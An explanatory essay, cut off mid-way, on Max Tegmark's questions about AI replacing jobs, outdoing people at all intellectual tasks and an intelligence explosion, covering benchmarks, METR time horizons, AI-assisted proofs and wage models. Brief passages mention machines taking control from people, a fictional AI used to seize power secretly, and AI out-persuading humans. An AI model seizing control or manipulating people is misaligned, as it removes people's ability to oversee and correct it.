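# Will machines outpace human intellect, and what role would people have after an intelligence explosion?

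## The three questions Tegmark posed in 2015

*Let's Get Prepared!* is a short essay on artificial intelligence that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in January 2015 for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and other writers. That year's question was what they thought about machines that think. Tegmark replied with three questions that he considered classic. What happens to people if machines gradually take over their jobs? Will machines ever "outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks", and if so, when? After that, will an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in the ability of machines, leave people far behind, and what role, if any, would they then have?

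Tegmark did not answer the three questions. His main claim was that what people do about AI, by which he mostly meant research, is more interesting than what they think about it. He argued that engineers naturally begin by making a technology work, but once success is in sight, somebody has to study its effects, much as the people who learned to make fire went on to develop extinguishers and fire codes. Studying the effects matters more when the technology is more powerful.

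Much of the rest of the essay lists eight opinions that Tegmark wanted to dismiss. Some were that the machines are impossible or will not come in our lifetime, though most of the AI researchers at a conference he had just attended put the odds that they will above 50%. Others were about whether to worry. One was that machines could not control people. Tegmark replied that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and that a species which gives up its place as the smartest might give up control too. He answered the point that AI bears nobody any malice by saying that it could do harm without malice, just as people who build a dam can flood an anthill without hating the ants.

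The contrast between thinking and doing is a little overdrawn, because what it makes sense to do depends a good deal on what one thinks will happen. A government that expects a slow loss of jobs has reason to work on taxes and benefits, while one that expects an intelligence explosion within a few years has reason to work on controlling the machines. Tegmark's narrower point, that nobody has to settle the questions before starting to prepare, is more convincing.

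Tegmark grew up in Stockholm and made his name as a cosmologist before his research turned towards machine learning during the 2010s. He wrote the essay as a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. The institute was then about eight months old, having held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Volunteers ran it at first, according to its *About us*, and its first grants for AI safety research came later in 2015. The conference that Tegmark mentions took place in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 and brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists.

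The institute has since grown to more than 20 full-time staff and become more combative. In March 2023 it called for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a couple of weeks earlier. Tegmark now wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. He chose his questions as a party to the dispute, though economists and forecasters who share none of his worries work on the same ones.

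Tegmark (2017) returned to these questions in his book *Life 3.0*. Chapter 3 covers jobs, wages and the prospect of human-level machines, chapter 4 covers the intelligence explosion, and chapter 5 sketches twelve possible futures after it. In an interview that year with Nadja Oertelt, *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he complained that scientists talked a lot about jobs and weapons but hardly at all about what happens once machines outsmart people at everything. He accepted that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook who expected such machines to take much longer, might well be right. But he thought it better to be ready a little too early than a little too late if there was a significant chance that they would come soon.

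### The vocabulary

*Life 3.0* opens with a short story that uses most of the necessary terms. The Omegas, a secretive group inside a company, have built an AI system called Prometheus and focused on a single skill, programming AI systems. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. Prometheus is slightly worse at this than they are but vastly faster, and within an hour it has redesigned itself once. By 2 p.m. version 5.0 is running, with test results that astonish them, and by nightfall they put version 10.0 to work earning money.

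Prometheus is an AI model, a program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written for each task. Training a present-day model means adjusting a very large set of numbers inside the program, a little at a time, until its outputs fit many examples or score well on practice problems. The computing power used for training, experiments and running the finished model is called compute. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A good score is direct evidence of how well a model does those tasks, but weaker evidence of how well it would do a job, which usually includes a lot that no test-writer thought of.

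An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, to reach a goal it has been given. For example, a model works as an agent when it opens a program's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again until the fault is gone, rather than just answering a question about what is wrong with the code. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, and the set changes quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind.

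Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people. Companies and forecasters define the term differently, and some definitions are much easier to meet than others, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only be using different definitions. Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task. Prometheus is neither on its first night, because it programs superbly but on Sunday morning it is still bad at making films.

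"Super intelligence" has also acquired a second, much looser meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", in an order whose text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have defined. A service that recommends films would fit that definition. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", he meant it in the older and far more demanding sense, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained to readers that he was not using the president's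 word.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It can lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in machine ability. The British mathematician Irving Good argued in 1965 that such a rise would follow once a machine surpassed people at everything, including the design of machines. But recursive self-improvement can also occur without an explosion. It is already happening at a company whose models write part of the code for its next models. If each generation then adds less than the one before and takes as long to build, progress slows even as the process continues.

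### Why intelligence has no single score

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he deliberately leaves "complex" vague. A machine can meet the definition without being conscious. Different goals require different abilities, and in the interview with Oertelt, Tegmark gives the examples of multiplying numbers, remembering things, driving a car and empathising. He concludes that no single number, such as an IQ, can measure them all.

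If one machine multiplies better and another drives better, calling either more intelligent requires deciding how much weight to give each skill, and Tegmark's definition doesn't specify the weights. The problem is milder with people, because those who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, so an average loses less information. Machines need not follow that pattern; a pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any mathematician but can do nothing else.

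A machine that is better than humans at every intellectual task is more intelligent than they are, however anyone weights the tasks. Tegmark asks about this case when he writes "all intellectual tasks", so his question makes sense even though it makes no sense to treat "human-level intelligence" as a point on a scale.

Others have tried to supply the missing weights. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from a similar idea, success at goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into an equation that gives any machine one score:

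Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the machine can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle generate, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. In theory this yields a single number, but nobody can compute K exactly. There is also no particular reason why environments with shorter descriptions should matter more to an employer, or to a government worried about losing control.

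Money raises a different problem for any definition of intelligence in terms of goals. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could accomplish far more, but few would say the money had made them more intelligent. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* addresses this by dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses. This matters for machines because a model may solve a problem only by using an enormous amount of compute. Whether that counts as beating a person depends on whether one judges the answer alone or also considers the compute used.

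### How the questions depend on each other

Tegmark's questions form a sequence. Machines gradually take jobs, at some point they outcompete people at all intellectual tasks, and "afterward" there may be an intelligence explosion. But each step has different requirements, and the steps could happen in another order. To replace workers, machines must do the work employers pay for, well enough and at a lower price. The second step requires them to outperform people at every intellectual task, whereas an explosion may require them to excel only at AI research, provided they are good enough at it to keep improving their successors.

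Tegmark's verb "outcompete" covers both doing better work than people and doing it for less money, and an answer to his question has to specify which it means. In his story, the Omegas first set Prometheus to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online chores such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can handle about half of the categories of chore, and those only "acceptably well", but it makes a profit because each dollar spent on computing brings in more than two. The people who used to do these chores may well have done them better, but they cost more. Conversely, a model that outdid every radiologist but cost ten times a radiologist's fee to run would leave most radiologists in work.

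Machines could take most jobs without an intelligence explosion. Tractors and combine harvesters took over most farm work in rich countries without having any intellect. In Tegmark's story, robots far less intelligent than humans gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, retail, construction, mining, farming and several other sectors. The story is not a pure example of job loss without an explosion, because those robots appear in a technology boom that Prometheus sets off. But human engineers could conceivably develop similar machines by themselves over several decades, and a warehouse robot that cannot design a better one would not set off an intelligence explosion.

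An explosion could also come while most jobs remain. In the fictional story of the Omegas, theirs is well under way by the first Friday night, and hardly anyone has lost a job. Better computer hardware takes up to two years, and the robots take longer. Some of the delay is due to the Omegas' secrecy and their fear of letting Prometheus run a factory, but some of it would hold for anyone, since engineers have to understand a new design before they can build it, and factories take time to build. A story isn't evidence of how long the gap would be, but this one does show that "machines can now improve themselves rapidly" and "machines have taken most jobs" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

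"All intellectual tasks" is also a much stronger condition than "most jobs". A single exception means it isn't met, whereas machines could take nine in ten jobs despite hundreds of exceptions. But meeting it would not by itself end human employment. Machines that outdid everyone at thinking might be physically unable to repair a boiler, or cost too much to run, and some customers would still pay for a human priest or pianist.

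The remaining question, what role people would have afterwards, concerns at least two things, their living standards and their power. In the story these move in opposite directions. Many displaced workers find jobs in community projects that the Omegas' companies fund, and polls show most voters content with their lives, while control of the planet passes to a small group that the voters do not suspect exists. There, people use a machine to take power, but Tegmark's more recent worry is about the machines themselves. In October 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), reported an interview in which he asked whether people would remain masters of the Earth after building superintelligent machines and, if not, why they should agree to build them.

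## Whether machines can outdo people at every intellectual task

### The argument from physics

In his 2015 essay, Tegmark used one sentence to answer people who thought smarter machines were impossible. He wrote that his brain consists of quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics prevents a more intelligent arrangement. That sentence makes three claims, some easier to doubt than others.

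A good deal of biology supports the claim that the brain is matter that computes. A neuron takes in signals from other neurons, combines them and either fires or stays silent, and nobody has found anything in it that is missing from the rest of physics. Drugs, injuries and electric currents all change how people think, as one would expect if brain tissue does the thinking. People who believe that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject the argument here, and nothing in physics compels them to accept it.

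The next claim is that computation does not depend on the material that carries it out. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given the right program and enough memory and time, can follow any step-by-step procedure that any other computer can. Engineers can build every logical function from copies of one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. The gates can be made from many kinds of parts, including transistors, valves and electromagnetic relays. As far as anyone knows, neurons obey equations that a computer can solve to any desired accuracy, given enough time. So a large enough computer could do what a brain does, if only by simulating it cell by cell.

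Finally, no known law limits intelligence to the human level. A human brain must be small enough at birth to pass through the birth canal, it runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second. A data centre can fill several warehouses and send signals at a large fraction of the speed of light. Even a machine that copied a good mathematician would outperform the original if it ran ten times as fast.

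If all of this holds, machines that outdo people at every intellectual task are possible. But the argument doesn't establish when, how or at what price they could be built. Fusion power is physically possible too, since the Sun runs on it, yet after some seventy years of trying nobody has a fusion power station that sells electricity. Imitating a brain cell by cell may be a similar case, because nobody knows how to record a human brain in enough detail, and the simulation might need far more compute than exists.

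### Penrose, Kelly and LeCun

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that the brain merely computes. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), builds on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, provided it is free of contradictions and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such set, a statement G that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". The rules indeed cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argued that if a program captured everything a mathematician could ever establish, the mathematician could study the program, construct its G and see that G is true, which the program cannot prove. He concluded that no program can capture what mathematicians do.

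The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can "see that G is true". G is true only if the rules are free of contradictions, so the mathematician must already know that they are. Otherwise, anyone can establish only "if the rules are consistent, then G", which the program can prove too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. People are also not especially good at telling whether rules are consistent. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were safe until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Gödel's theorem also limits a machine that asserts only what it can prove from fixed axioms, whereas present-day AI models, like mathematicians, guess and are sometimes wrong.

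Penrose's argument also requires a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm surroundings would destroy such quantum states within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything. Hameroff disputes the calculation. But even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers who understood the effect could presumably build a machine that used it.

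In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of Wired, objected to ranking minds on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, so it beats people on that dimension and loses on others, and he concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Tegmark's question avoids this problem because it covers every task, so more depends on Kelly's further claim that no machine will ever be ahead on all of them. He argued that you cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose device does each job worse than a device built for that job. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

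Such trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed. A pocketknife has to fit in a pocket, but an AI system can grow, and it only has to beat people, not every specialised machine. Its builders can also combine specialist programs and add one that chooses between them, since employers would hardly care whether one program or twenty did the work. Developments since 2017 also count against Kelly's prediction of mostly narrow minds for narrow jobs, because a single frontier model now writes software, translates and does mathematics.

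Kelly's argument about speed is stronger. Turing showed that one computer can do whatever another can, given enough time, but in practice speed often matters. Kelly argued that thinking which runs well on one material will not run equally well on a very different one, so the only practical way to get very humanlike thought is to use living tissue, and having a baby is cheaper than making that tissue artificially. This is a serious problem for imitating a brain in silicon, but less of a problem for outdoing people, since a machine need not think as they do. Kelly himself compared AI with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings.

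Kelly also asked whether human intelligence might already be at the maximum. It wasn't in the narrow skills where we can check. Chess programs caught up with the world champion in 1997 and kept improving until no human player had a realistic chance of beating them.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start his own company, objects only to large language models as the means of getting there. These AI models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and he has called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things. Another is that mistakes compound. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words stays right is (1 − e)ⁿ.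 If e is 0.001 and n is 5,000, that chance is less than 1%.

The formula assumes that every error is final and independent of the others. But a model can reread its work, run its code and fix what fails. Models now finish tasks far longer than the formula would allow. The point about text is harder to settle because developers also train frontier models on images and on practice problems with automatic scoring. If such a model succeeds, that might refute LeCun, or he might reply that it is no longer just a language model. He doesn't dispute that machines can overtake people, only that this method will get them there.

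### Moravec's landscape

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared improving computers to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had long since covered the lowlands, where human calculators and record clerks used to work, and had reached the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. Tegmark adopted the image in *Life 3.0* and pointed out that the water might reach the design of AI itself.

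Height in this landscape represents how hard a task is for a machine. Tasks that are hard for machines are often easy for people, and vice versa. Moravec argued that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had hardly any time to evolve, so people see and move without noticing how hard it is. He therefore put theorem proving in the foothills, well below walking.

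The order he predicted has held up rather well. But a single water level implies the single scale that Kelly objected to, and real progress is more uneven than that metaphor suggests. A machine can be far better than people at one task and worse at a similar one, so we have to compare them task by task.

### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, compares machines with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. They time skilled people on them, or estimate the time where nobody has done the task. They then run an AI agent on each task several times and fit a curve to the results:

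p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose h and β to fit the curve to the data. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, and the agent may finish much sooner.

METR gave most of the values below in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and added the later ones to its running chart.

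| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The Claude models come from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its model, which cut recent values by up to 20%, so the middle rows are probably a little high. The trend still holds. METR found that the horizon has doubled roughly every six and a half months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. In 2017 Kelly asked for evidence that AI doubles in power at regular intervals and said he could find none. METR's finding is that kind of evidence, though it covers only one dimension and mostly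 software tasks.

The test has now reached the limit of what it can measure. To locate h, METR needs tasks that a model completes about half the time, and its collection holds few that take a person longer than a couple of working days. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, METR can tell that h is large but not how large. It therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Making longer tasks is slow and expensive because it means paying experts to spend weeks on each one.

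A 50% chance of success is also a low bar. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on its earlier set of tasks, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. If the model had made fatal errors at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would have been about a third of the 50% one (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or an hour and a half, but it was less than a tenth. So the model was also failing a fair number of quite short tasks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking it.

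But the stricter 80% horizon is growing quickly too. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would reach the current 50% horizon in a little over a year, even if today's gap is tenfold.

### Puzzles, hard mathematics and persuasion

AI models have an advantage in software because companies train them heavily on it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to avoid that advantage. It consists of small game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%,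 according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Both figures are for the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the puzzle, passes on its moves and decides what it keeps in view from earlier moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, so it is the score to use for comparing models. For the higher score, the foundation let Astra use memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Whether to count 99.9% depends on whether people are being compared with the model alone or with a complete system, which includes the harness, much as a notebook is part of how a person gets through a long calculation. But the score changed by 37 points with the note-taking software, which suggests that the ability is fragile.

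Progress in mathematics has been just as abrupt. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that the non-profit Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the benchmark exhausted. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all its FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to a corrected set of 43, but this explains at most a small part of the rise.

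The results for persuasion are more surprising because Moravec's map places social interaction on the peaks, where people were supposed to keep their lead for longer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems changed minds more effectively than the debaters and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are better evidence than a questionnaire because the donors gave something up. Persuading strangers is only a small part of social life, though, and it tells us little about leading a team or bringing up a child.

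### Two prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that the problems "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By late 2026 people working with AI had claimed solutions to two of them.

Such claims need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. The two later claims are much better supported, though one more than the other.

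The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question asks whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called a blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which gives an internal system's proof that a blowup can happen. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and Mint reports that they took 88 hours. The proof uses an outside force pushing the fluid, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's wording of the problem allows. Three days after publication, the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over a review.

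As of November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. How much of it was new is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations with AI help, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts. OpenAI denies it. Experts had expected this problem to be the next one solved, so people may have been close to solving it themselves. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger claim, a blowup with no outside force. Nobody can fully check it until they release a missing file of numerical data, Hindustan Times notes.

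The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the size of its error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a known series of exceptions, all these points lie on one vertical line. If he was right, the error is as small as it can be. On the same 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the hypothesis.

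He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that, because the kernel might have a bug, programmers have written independent versions in other languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the rest. The code could also prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis, which no kernel would detect.

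Mathematicians checked for both within a day. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran all 175,187 files through the kernel and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and other checkers confirmed this. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

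So the proof is very unlikely to be wrong. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved the next day because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and no person yet fully understood the argument. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. If that is right, almost all of the original was unnecessary, and people may soon understand it.

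One mathematician, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, a frontier model. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he saw how two ideas might combine and steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then outpaced him. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he doubted any human was about to find this proof. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a manuscript of about 940 pages that attempts a different proof without AI, but he admits that it still has gaps.

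The proof is also relevant to Penrose's argument. Gödel's theorem guarantees that any fixed set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable, but a formal argument of exactly the kind Gödel studied was enough to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### What a computer can check and what it cannot

Mathematics suits machines, despite its difficulty, because a proof needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a checker reliably picks out a correct one, then 10,000 independent attempts succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. OpenAI's agents did not simply guess independently, but they had the same advantage, since failed attempts used up only compute. Unreliability does far more harm in a job where every step must be right and nobody checks the intermediate results. A worker who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the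 time has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of finishing such a job correctly.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that models could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are largely compatible, because no proof checker exists for a wedding plan. The couple finds out whether the caterer was a good choice only late and only once, and they may not agree on the answer.

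Even within mathematics, machines are better at some tasks than others. A mathematician's intellectual work includes explaining results so that others can use them, which OpenAI's system did badly. Its Navier-Stokes manuscript is 166 dense pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper would need serious rewriting before it taught anybody much. A strong graduate student would probably have explained the proof better.

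None of the tests so far requires a machine to touch anything. That is reasonable for a question about intellectual tasks, but intellectual and physical work overlap. A surgeon decides what to do next partly by how the tissue feels, and a mechanic may find a fault by listening while turning a bolt. Moravec put hand-eye coordination on the peaks for this reason, and LeCun's doubts about learning from text are most convincing for this kind of work. If such work counts as intellectual, high scores in mathematics and persuasion are very little evidence of whether machines can do it.

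### Putting a number on "all tasks"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with 32 others, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes a way to measure how far machines are from that level. The measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. A model is tested in ten areas taken from the theory and can earn up to ten points in each, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

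| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting psychologists, who have tested it in humans for a century. But psychologists' account of how mental abilities relate to one another is based on human test scores, and it may not apply to machines.

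The equal weights are hard to defend. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories but lost only ten points for it, though a person who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions is generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Models can partly compensate by keeping long notes or searching old files, and better software around the models may make that good enough for many purposes, but Reynolds regards it as faking a memory.

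An average score is the wrong measure for Tegmark's question, which depends on a machine's worst area, where GPT-5 scored zero. Scores are also capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, when it could not have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that can help prove it gains no points. To find out whether machines outdo everyone at everything, researchers would have to allow scores above ten and compare machines with the best people in each area, which is much more expensive than comparing them with an educated adult.

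## How automation sets wages when machines can do every task

Economists who model AI's effect on wages often assume that machines can do every paid task, including manual work, which is a stronger assumption than Tegmark's question requires. Their estimates of what an hour of a person's time would then be worth range from far more than today to too little to buy food, mostly because they make different assumptions about what else is scarce.

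### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Many of them start from the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed over several papers. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for instance, records payments, adds them up, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner. When software takes over the first two tasks, the direct effect is less demand for her time. But the software also makes bookkeeping cheaper, so firms buy more of it and have money left over for other things, which raises the demand for tasks that still need a person. New tasks may also appear, such as choosing and setting up the software. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that new tasks in which people have an advantage always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.

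Wages rise as long as cheaper production and new tasks add more demand for workers than machines take away. Over the past two centuries, they added much more. Farm machinery displaced most farm workers, and their grandchildren became machinists, nurses and accountants on higher pay. But the size of that difference can change. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, as well as fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

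This relies on people being better suited to the new tasks than machines are. That was a safe assumption about tractors, which cannot learn other work such as accounting. If a machine can learn any new task as quickly as a person can, new tasks create work for machines.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that even new jobs only recombine small steps that people already perform. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, which consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do every such step could do the job as soon as it existed. This probably overstates what present-day models can do, because their errors add up over a long job, but it fairly describes machines that can do every task.

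### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee retell the comparison with figures that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number of horses fell to three million by 1960. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark retells this as a conversation between two horses looking at an early car in 1900, in which one worries about technological unemployment and the other replies that new jobs for horses have always turned up.

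The second horse reasons much like an economist who points to two centuries of rising wages, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on that record alone. Slow adoption can also mislead. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet's claim that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Even in 1940, a farmer could easily have concluded that horses would not be replaced, since most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

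Most economists dismissed Leontief's argument at the time because people can retrain for all kinds of work while a horse can only pull and carry, according to Commonweal. Retraining is a good defence against tractors, but not against a machine that can also do whatever the person retrains for. *You are not a horse* makes the economist's objection that the assumption that AI will become a perfect substitute for people "is doing all the work". This is correct, so the comparison with horses only illustrates what could happen to the demand for labour if such machines arrive, and is not evidence that they will.

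The comparison with horses fails entirely when it comes to what happens to the workers. Horses became fewer because their owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. Nobody owns a bookkeeper, and she may have savings, a pension and a vote, so her income need not collapse even if her wage does.

### Comparative advantage and the price of an AI-hour

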